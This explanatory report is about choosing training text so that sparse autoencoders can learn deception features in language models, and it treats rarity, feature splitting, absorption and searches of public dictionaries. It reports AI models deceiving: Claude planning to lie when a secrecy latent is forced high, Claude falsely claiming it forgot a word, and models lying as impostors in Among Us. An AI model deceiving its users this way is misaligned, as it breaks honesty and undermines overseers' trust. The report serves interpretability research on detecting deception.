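# Choosing training text for sparse autoencoders when searching for deception features: sampling bias and coverage

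## What a sparse autoencoder learns from its training text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of parts. Ideally, each part stands for one thing a person could name. To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of text through a language model, collect the resulting activity, and train the SAE to rebuild it. Text about cooking produces activity about cooking, so the choice of text affects which parts the SAE learns. This matters to anyone studying whether and how a model represents deception, meaning acting to cause or maintain a false belief in someone else.

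### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. The activation has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

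Most work with SAEs assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation lies along that direction. Such a direction is called a feature, and it need not line up with any single neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Because any one token involves few concepts, the overlapping directions seldom interfere much with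 one another.

This explanation is now in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly legible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time) are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. By contrast, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the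 smallest.

If Cammarata is right about neurons inside MLP blocks, a searcher could examine those neurons directly and would have no SAE training text to choose. But the dispute doesn't cover the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, which many SAEs take as input. Cunningham and colleagues point out that there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates there.

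### One token through the autoencoder

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths *f*, one for each unit. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation *x̂*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *W* and *b* are weights and offsets that training adjusts. Each unit is a latent, and its column in *W_d* is its direction. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and their number is the width. Training minimises a loss, averaged over all the tokens in the training text:

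$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term penalizes the total strength of the latents, so that most stay at zero on most tokens. The directions need a fixed length, or the penalty has to take their length into account. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

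This invented example is small enough to work through by hand. Each activation has two numbers, and the SAE has three latents whose directions point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, each encoder offset is −0.1, the decoder offset is zero, and λ is 0.1. The token is "promise", in a sentence where the speaker doesn't intend to keep the promise, and its activation is (2.0, 0.3).

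1. The encoder multiplies and adds the offsets, which gives 1.9, −0.84 and −1.36.
2. ReLU turns these into strengths of 1.9, 0 and 0.
3. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0), which is (1.9, 0).
4. The part that the SAE failed to rebuild, the reconstruction error, is (0.1, 0.3). Its square is 0.10, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, and the loss is 0.29.

If the active latent stands for commitments, someone who reads the latents will see only a commitment on this token. If the model used the 0.3 component to represent that the promise was false, that information is now in the reconstruction error, whose squared length is only about 2% of the activation's.

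A fourth latent along (0, 1) would represent it. At a strength of 0.3, that latent would cut the squared error to 0.01 and add 0.03 to the penalty, for a loss of 0.23. But researchers fix the number of latents before training starts, and training minimizes the average loss over all the text. Using one of those latents to lower the loss by 0.06 on each false promise is worthwhile only if the training text contains enough false promises.

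An SAE is usually described by two summary numbers, L0 (the average number of latents active on a token) and explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that the SAE rebuilds). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. L0 was below 300 and explained variance was at least 65%, so as much as 35% of the variation could be unexplained. In the widest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Some of these may have been useless, but a working latent for something too rare to appear in the sample would also have been counted as dead.

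SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the strengths sparse. A ReLU SAE, the kind described above, relies on the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest strengths on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a strength only if it exceeds a threshold, and its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. This choice affects which concepts an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that ReLU and JumpReLU work well only for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while TopK assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Some concepts take up more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a plane. Nobody knows which shape deception has in a given model, so failing to find a deception feature with one type of SAE is weak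 evidence that the model has none.

### Concepts that split, leak and merge

A sparse autoencoder often divides one concept among several latents, which is called feature splitting. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384 they found many more. Someone looking for a single deception latent might instead find separate ones for bluffing at cards, tax fraud and white lies.

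Absorption is harder to notice. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes general latents that develop systematic gaps wherever a more specific latent can take over. The sparsity penalty causes these gaps. If the direction of a "tax fraud" latent already includes some "deception", leaving the general deception latent at zero reduces the penalty. The general latent then appears to work on most examples but misses every case of tax fraud.

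A sparse autoencoder can also merge concepts into one latent. If red things in the training text are usually triangles, a single "red triangle" latent is sparser than separate latents for "red" and "triangle". *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a related effect in a toy model, where the true concepts are known. When two concepts tended to occur together, the latent for one also included a component of the other. When they tended to exclude each other, that component was negative, and when they were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix. Such correlations depend on the training text, so if nearly all the lies in a training set occur in crime stories, a latent for lying will probably also partly represent crime.

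Widening an SAE does not reliably help it learn rare concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points from a circle lowered their loss slightly by dividing the circle into more arcs, from 4 to 8 to 24. An SAE that can lower its loss this way may use new latents to subdivide a common concept it already represents instead of learning rare ones.

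### Three bodies of text

Every labelled latent depends on three datasets, which are easy to confuse, and any of them can introduce bias. Bricken and colleagues describe all three. They trained their model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and their SAEs on 8 billion activations from 40 million passages of the Pile. To display what each latent responds to, they used a 100-million-token subset. All the text came from one source, which is not typical.

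**The model's training text** limits which features a sparse autoencoder can find. One latent in that study fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and was active on 0.02% of tokens. The Pile contains a lot of scientific writing, and the concept would have been of little use to a model trained on few papers. Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find latents for deception, since varied training text contains many stories of people betraying each other. For the same reason, the first deception latents to turn up are likely to be about human liars, many of them fictional.

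An SAE's training text determines which of the model's concepts get a latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list concepts from SAEs trained on different collections. Those from news headlines included protests, cats and the film industry, while those from speeches in the US Congress included postal reform, North Dakota and people named Katie. For a chat model, the obvious gap would be conversations between a user and an assistant, the setting in which the model would deceive anyone. The text used to train the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs resembled parts of the model's pretraining data and contained no such conversations. The latents may still work on conversations, since the same SAEs, trained only on text, had latents that responded correctly to images.

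It is unclear how much it matters if an SAE's training text differs from the model's. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, then counted the latents that appeared in both. On Pythia 2.8B, the pairs shared 29% of latents when trained on the model's own output, and 13% when trained on FLAN, a set of instructions and answers unlike the model's training data. On the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the gap was only 71% to 61%, and a different instruction set did as well as the model's own output. In a separate comparison, ordinary web text did better than the model's own output on four of five models. So text unlike the model's training data can make the latents less stable, but web text does not create this mismatch for models trained on it.

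The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. An SAE trained on 5 million activations had a close match in the reference for 2% of its latents, and one trained on 50 million had a match for 29%. Reconstruction was near the reference level at both sizes. Some of the mismatch would appear even between two runs on identical data, but a good reconstruction score is still weak evidence of which latents are in the dictionary.

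Latents may also describe the text rather than the model. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model with randomised weights, and automated descriptions of its latents got a higher median score than those for the real model. Many of these latents fired on a single token, which is easy to describe. The researchers therefore also removed latents and checked that the real model's predictions changed as expected.

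**The labelling text** determines what people think a latent means. The usual method, which Cunningham and colleagues followed, is to collect passages on which the latent fires and have a language model describe what they have in common. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Suppose a latent fires when an assistant is about to give an answer it represents as false, and also, more weakly, on dialogue in spy novels. If the labelling set is made up of web pages that include the novels but hardly any assistant text, the label will be "spy fiction", and someone scanning the labels for deception will miss the latent. Using neurons instead would not remove this problem, because descriptions of neurons also change with the dataset, according to earlier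 work cited by Shone and Dunlap.

### Looking for deception

The latents worth finding are those that matter when the model itself deceives. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and deception, and manipulating them changed the model's output, but they cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent that fires on a passage about a con man shows that the model represents con men, but not that the latent matters when the model deceives.

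An SAE may not be the best tool for every part of finding deception features. Where labelled examples exist, a dense probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the raw activations, is hard to beat. Peng and colleagues review a test on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents failed to outperform dense probes. They conclude that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. Studying deception involves both kinds of task, because people can label a lie but do not know what else is active inside the model when it produces one. In one deception example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for internal conflict, which they say they might not have predicted.

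When a search for a concept's latent finds nothing, the model may not have the concept. Alternatively, the concept may be too rare in the SAE's training text to get its own latent, split across many narrow latents, present in a layer nobody examined, or captured by a mislabeled latent. Examining the dictionary alone can't show which explanation is correct.

Training on more relevant text could help, because general text contains few cases of deception, and fewer still in which an AI is the deceiver. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for training SAEs on a single domain, because an SAE of fixed width trained on broad text uses its capacity on the most common patterns. Its medical SAEs had more specific and more interpretable latents than general ones of the same capacity. Medical text already exists in bulk, written by doctors in the course of their work, but someone has to select or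 write deception text, and their guesses about what deception looks like will shape it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked out candidate "reasoning" latents by contrasting reasoning text with other text, then inserted a few tokens associated with those latents into text with no reasoning in it. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates still fired. Their experiment concerned the selection of latents, not the training of SAEs, but a training set full of words like "secretly" and "lied" could lead to the same mistake of treating latents that respond to particular words as evidence of a broader concept.

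Templeton and colleagues noticed that latents often respond both to a thing and to discussion of it, though they describe this observation as very preliminary. For example, their latent for security flaws fired on flawed code and on prose about flaws. If deception latents worked the same way, general text with a fair amount of writing about deception might be enough for training, and nobody would need to collect examples of models lying.

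## Why rare concepts are left out

General text contains some deception, so an SAE trained on it could learn a dedicated latent for deception. Whether it does depends heavily on how often the concept is active in the model on that text, because training lowers the average loss over all tokens, and a concept absent from nearly all of them contributes almost nothing to that average.

### What a dedicated latent saves

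Suppose a concept is present on a fraction *p* of tokens. Where it is present, it adds a component of length *a* to the activation, along a direction that no existing latent covers. Without a latent for the concept, the SAE rebuilds none of this component and the squared error is *a*². A dedicated latent with strength *f* reduces the error to (*a* − *f*)² but adds λ*f* to the sparsity penalty, for a total of

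$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best strength, *f* = *a* − λ/2, which is slightly below the true value because of the penalty. At that strength the total is λ*a* − λ²/4. On each token where the concept is present, the latent therefore saves

$$a^2-\left(\lambda a-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right)=\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

On every other token it stays at zero and saves nothing. Averaged over the whole training text, the latent lowers the loss by

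$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

The false promise in the previous section had *a* = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, so the best strength is 0.25 and the saving is 0.0625, slightly more than the 0.06 from a strength of 0.3. If one token in a hundred thousand involved a false promise, the average saving per token would be about 0.0000006.

This formula is linear in frequency and quadratic in strength. If we ignore the penalty, a concept that the model represents half as strongly has to occur four times as often to be worth the same. If *a* is below λ/2, the best strength is zero, and adding text will not make a latent worthwhile. Someone looking for such a faint concept would have to lower the penalty instead.

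This idealisation assumes that the concept's direction is orthogonal to all the others, its strength never varies, the latent fires exactly when the concept is present, and training finds the best use for every latent. It applies to SAEs with a penalty on total strength. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but to fire on a token, a new latent must displace one of the *k* already active there, so the saving is *pa*² minus whatever the displaced latents were contributing.

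*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* makes similar assumptions and acknowledges that absorption and overlapping features violate them. In its model, the expected loss is a sum over concepts, each weighted by its frequency, so training amounts to dividing a fixed number of latents among the concepts. If every concept is either present or absent, the best division gives one latent to each of the most frequent concepts until the latents run out, regardless of how much each concept matters to people.

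Rarity also slows learning. Training adjusts a latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires, so a latent that rarely fires gets a small average adjustment. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that infrequent activation slows ordinary dictionary learning. A latent that would lower the loss may therefore fail to form before training ends.

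### A rare concept against a common one

Because the number of latents is fixed, a latent for a rare concept has to reduce the training loss more than other uses of that latent would. Another use is to divide a common concept more finely, such as by separating commas in dates from commas in addresses. If this distinction applied to one token in a hundred, it could reduce the total loss more than a latent for a rare concept, even if the reduction on each token were very small.

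| Use of one latent | Share of tokens | Saving when present | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare concept, general text only | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Finer division of a common concept | 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Rare concept, with targeted text added | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |

On general text, the finer division saves 100 times as much in total as the rare concept, although it saves only a thousandth as much on each token where it applies. Suppose someone replaces 0.5% of the training mix with targeted text in which the rare concept is present on 2% of tokens. The rare concept's share of all tokens rises to 0.005 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. The common concept's share hardly changes, so the rare concept now saves ten times as much in total as the finer division.

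In a run of 400 million tokens, the targeted text would take up 2 million, and occurrences of the concept would rise from 40 to about 40,000.

The result depends heavily on how densely the concept occurs in the added text. In a long story about a fraud, the concept might be active on only a few tokens, where somebody lies. If it were present on 0.02% of the targeted tokens instead of 2%, the finer division would still be worth ten times as much as a latent for the concept. In real training, many other uses also compete for latents, and a concept gets one only if it is worth more than the least valuable use that still gets one. Nobody can calculate that threshold in advance for a real model, but there is some evidence about where it lies.

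### Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known measurement, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had latents in their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. For each category, they chose 100 to 200 concepts with single-word names that have few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the training text.

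To look for a concept's latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote a description of what each latent fired on. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that rarely or never appeared did not. For each SAE, the researchers found the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent. This threshold was consistently slightly lower than one divided by the number of live (not dead) latents. The widest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little below one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live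 latents.

The rare concept in the worked example, at one token in 10 million, would be borderline for that SAE. Many SAEs are far narrower, with 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Templeton and colleagues did not test widths that small, but if their rule held there, the thresholds would be near one token in 16,000 and one in 65,000. The concept's frequency would be far below both thresholds in general text but above both in the targeted text.

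An SAE can lack latents for concepts that the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their widest SAE. They could measure this gap because a complete list of boroughs exists. Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of deception that a model represents, so the same measurement can't be made for deception.

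An SAE can retain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Similarly, an SAE might represent a lie through a latent for false statements and another for persuasion. The information would survive in the reconstruction, but someone scanning a list of latent labels for "deception" would not find a match.

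The researchers point out that the frequency result also has a confound. The SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's own, so a name that was rare in one was rare in the other. The SAE may have had too few examples of the rare elements (a small *p* in the formula), or the model may have learned them poorly and represented them weakly (a small *a*). Adding text to the SAE's training mix would fix the first problem but might do little for the second.

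Mentions of chemical elements are unusually easy to count because one can search for the elements' names. A search for "lied" and "deceived" would find a lot of writing about lies but miss most of the lies themselves, which are seldom labeled as such. Any estimate of how often deception occurs in a body of text is therefore much rougher.

### More data of the same kind

A longer training run on the same text would contain more examples of a rare concept. The data-budget study by Ghosh and colleagues, published in October 2026, gives some idea of how much this helps. The researchers collected activations from Gemma-2-2B and two other language models, all on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They trained four types of SAE: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token) and Matryoshka BatchTopK (which also trains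 smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one).

One measure of an SAE's reconstruction is how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activation, on a scale where 1 means the model predicts as well as before. BatchTopK SAEs trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B scored on average only 0.007 higher than those trained on 5 million, and 0.002 higher than those trained on 50 million.

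The latents themselves took much longer to stabilize. The researchers paired each latent with one in the 500-million reference, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a strict match only if both pairings gave the same reference latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

| Model | SAE type | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
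| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

Looser matching makes the small run look more like the reference. At 5 million activations, the two pairings agreed on a counterpart for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents. But a counterpart can represent an unrelated concept. In one moderately aligned pair from a ReLU SAE, the small run's latent fired on medical words, particularly about cancer, while its counterpart in the reference fired on mathematical expressions and code.

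The formula helps explain why reconstruction loss can level off while the dictionary is still changing. Leaving out the rare concept in the worked example raises the loss by 0.0000001 per token, so lacking ten thousand such concepts would raise an SAE's average loss by only 0.001. A searcher who stops training when the loss levels off may stop before rare latents have formed. The match rates do not prove this, because they are averages over the whole dictionary and don't show whether the latents that form late are the rare ones.

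At one token in 10 million, the rare concept would occur about 5 times in 50 million tokens and 50 times in 500 million. Training on more of the same text therefore provides more examples to learn from, but *p* stays the same, so dividing the common concept more finely is still worth 100 times as much as learning the rare one. Changing that ranking requires a different mix of text.

Selecting activations for variety changes the mix without requiring a choice of topic. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling mainly selected large activations, so it may not be a good way to pick up rare concepts that nobody thought to look for. For Gemma-2-2B, the average length of the chosen activations was 29% above normal when 5 million were chosen and 19% above when 50 million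 were chosen, while random sampling left it unchanged.

The SAEs trained on the varied samples were worse at reconstruction and generally worse on tests that edit latents to change one thing and leave others alone. Their latents were easier to describe, scoring better than those from random sampling in 79% of matched comparisons. None of the tests counted rare concepts, so the study does not show whether variety helps to find them. There is reason to doubt that it does for deception, because a faint concept, like the falsity of the promise in the earlier example, barely changes an activation. Farthest-point sampling would be unlikely to select such a token over an ordinary one with a large activation. Targeted text depends on someone guessing where the concept occurs, but it does not require the concept to be prominent.

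### Near zero and at zero

Research on image models shows more clearly what happens when a concept is very rare or absent, because people have labelled what the images contain. A vision model divides an image into small squares called patches, which serve as its tokens.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the vision model DINOv3's activations for 56,300 pictures of fish. They then used 4,600 other pictures, with ten body parts marked, to find the latent that best matched each part. They scored each match by average precision, which is high when a latent fires most strongly on the patches that show the part. Seven of the ten parts had a latent that scored at least 0.3. Parts that covered more patches had better-matching latents, and rare parts scored much lower. The researchers suggest that studying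 rare structures may require more data, targeted sampling or new training algorithms.

The pattern fits the frequency explanation, though ten body parts is a small sample. Parts that cover few patches are also small, and the vision model may represent small things less clearly. Average precision also tends to be lower for rare parts, because a latent firing at random would score roughly the part's share of all patches. Some of the gap between common and rare parts would therefore appear even if the SAE captured them equally well.

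Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* by changing only the SAE's training data. They took ten classes of images, again processed by DINOv3, and trained SAEs with and without one class, tench (a fish). Because the vision model stayed the same, the experiment also removes the confound in the Claude 3 Sonnet evidence. They measured detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of tench images that the latents detect).

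With tench in the training data, a single latent in a TopK SAE detected it with an F1 of 0.98. Without tench, no dedicated latent formed, but the best combination of latents learned from the other nine classes reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, removing tench lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74. The ReLU combination had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so it was usually right when it fired but missed about four in ten tench images. Detection of the other nine classes hardly changed.

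A dense probe scored about 0.998 on the images used to fit it, so the information about tench was still in the activations. The poorer detection therefore came from the dictionary, and a small *p* is enough to cause it, whatever the value of *a*. This report later describes a similar comparison with text, from an experiment on how chat models refuse requests.

The score of 0.80 is limited evidence that a search for deception would succeed. Zhang and colleagues used labelled tench images to choose the combination of latents. Someone without labels would see latents for other things, with no sign that a few of them together identify a fish. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest, and deception is unlikely to be as distinct from error, fiction and politeness. The experiment compares a class that made up about a tenth of the data with one that was absent, so it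 doesn't show how many examples would have been enough.

### What greater width can repair

If latents are scarce, adding more brings in rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in their SAEs with 4 million and 34 million latents, but nothing similar in the one with 1 million.

Widening the SAE takes a lot of compute, however. By their rule, reaching concepts ten times rarer takes about ten times as many live latents. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, as they tentatively assume, it takes ten times as much data. Training compute scales with the product of latents and data, so it would rise a hundredfold. In the worked example, 2 million tokens of targeted text made the concept a thousand times more frequent with no change in width.

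A wider dictionary also gains less than its nominal width suggests. The widest of the three SAEs had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but so many were dead that it had only about 11 times as many live ones.

Many of the live latents come from feature splitting. The narrowest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the widest had eleven. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

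How much width goes to waste depends on the shapes of the common features. The scaling study lets the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept fall as *i*^−(1+α), and lets the loss on each concept fall as *n*^−β when it has *n* latents. If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts that an SAE finds grows in proportion to its width *N*. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

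The researchers estimate from the firing rates of latents in some open SAEs that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7, though they call this speculative. They measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial data on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With this β and an α of 0.5, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide would find only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where a single very common concept could keep absorbing latents, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts.

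Real features may not behave like hollow spheres, on which only direction varies. When the researchers let a feature vary in strength too, which they consider more realistic, the SAE used about two latents per dimension and then stopped adding more. They think this is probably the strongest argument that SAEs waste few latents in practice, but they leave the question open.

Extra width can also make latents less reliable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from solid to striped. Wider dictionaries contained latents that matched the human labels better across a whole dataset, but those latents tended to respond less faithfully when a single attribute changed. Moderate widths gave the best balance. For deception, the equivalent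 would be a latent that correlates well with lies in a test set but stays active when someone edits a lie into a truth.

Some of the problems with wide SAEs may come from how researchers train them. Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, an SAE that has no encoder and instead finds each input's active latents in repeated steps. Its learning rule rescales updates to compensate for rarity, so in their theoretical analysis it learns rare and common features at the same local rate. On artificial data with known features, BeFOND detected the rare ones with few misses or false alarms.

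On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND kept improving as its width grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while standard SAEs largely levelled off. At 524,000 latents, BeFOND trained on about 6 million tokens matched SAEs trained on 8 billion in a test of whether single latents pick out labelled concepts. The test did not focus on rare concepts, so it is not yet clear how much rarer a concept BeFOND could find in a real model. If the gain carries over to rare concepts, finding them with BeFOND would take less targeted text.

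A wider dictionary or a better learning rule won't help an SAE learn a concept that never occurs in the training text. At *p* = 0, a latent for the concept wouldn't reduce the loss, however many latents the SAE has, and there are no examples from which to learn a direction. If a model represents lying to its user in a way that appears only in conversations, an SAE trained without conversations can at best describe that representation with latents learned from other text, as the SAEs trained without tench did with the fish.

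## Searching an existing dictionary for deception features

It makes sense to search existing dictionaries before collecting new text. Several are public, and a search takes little more than running prompts through the model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained dictionaries for Meta's Llama models on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Google DeepMind trained its Gemma Scope dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models on text resembling Gemma's pretraining data. The two sets of latents were therefore learned from different amounts of assistant text.

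### Labels and contrasts

The quickest method is to search the automatic labels for "deception" or "lying". This finds a latent only if the passages used to label it showed what it represents, which they may not have done for the "spy fiction" latent imagined earlier.

A search by contrast uses the model's behaviour instead:

1. Collect pairs of runs in which the model deceives in one and is honest in the other, and which are otherwise as alike as possible.
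2. Pass the activations through the SAE and average each latent's strength over the deceptive runs and over the honest runs.
3. Rank the latents by the difference between the two averages.
4. Read the passages on which the top latents fire, then test those latents on cases that played no part in the ranking.

Labels don't affect the ranking, so a mislabelled latent can still rank first. But a latent for anything else that differs between the two sets, including individual words, can also rank first.

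Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with a handful of prompts at a time. They kept latents that were active on every prompt about the concept, and often dropped those that were also active on "negative" prompts without it. A search can also compare two models. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that starts by selecting the latents whose activity changes most after a problematic fine-tuning.

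The most active latents are often not the ones that most affect the output. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured each latent's effect by setting it to zero. The Los Angeles Lakers latent had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most active. Over two such prompts, effect had a correlation of 0.12 with activity and about 0.81 with attribution, a fast estimate of effect from the model's gradients. Someone looking for the latents that produce a lie should therefore rank by attribution as well as activity.

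A search can also involve a lot of reading, because even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of latent strengths, many of them about syntax or word choice (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Der and colleagues averaged Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's activations over each turn of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and trained an SAE on the averages. When the model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74%, against 95% for the ordinary latents).

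A search can fail because the dictionary has no deception latent, because the latent's label is misleading, or because the test was poor, for example if the model was not deceiving anyone. A contrast search can expose a misleading label. A dense probe on the same activations can show whether they contain information about deception. The searcher can check the test by running the same procedure on a concept that the dictionary is known to contain.

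### The deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched mainly with targeted prompts, helped by automatic labels. Their list includes latents for people fooling or tricking others, for pretending to do things or lying about what one has done, and for biding one's time. The example passages are mostly about humans, as one would expect of SAEs trained without assistant conversations. For instance, the "treacherous turns" latent fired on complaints about companies that change their behaviour once they dominate a market.

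Some of these latents also changed what the model did. When the researchers held a secrecy latent at five times its highest normal strength, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. Their warning that knowing about lies differs from lying matters most here, because forcing a latent this high can reveal behavior that the model is capable of but may never show without intervention.

An experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that involved an actual falsehood is a better guide for searchers. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A latent for internal conflict was among those active just before the reply. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum strength, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Searching the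 labels for "deception" would have missed the internal-conflict latent.

The researchers also compared latents with a simpler method, steering with the difference between the model's activations on positive and negative prompts. In seven cases where steering with a latent had worked, the simpler method worked in two. This suggests a dictionary can help when examples are few, though the comparison covered only cases where the dictionary had succeeded. For the same reason, this work doesn't show how many deception concepts the dictionary lacks.

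### Among Us

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the party game of the same name. Two of the seven players are impostors, who secretly kill the others and try to avoid being voted out. The rules give impostors a reason to deceive, and the researchers supplied no examples of how to.

They used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. To find candidates, they gave the model factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest, and took the latents that differed most. They then checked how well each latent separated impostors from the other players, called crewmates. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a latent ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. These are five of the ten latents they report:

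| Automatic label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

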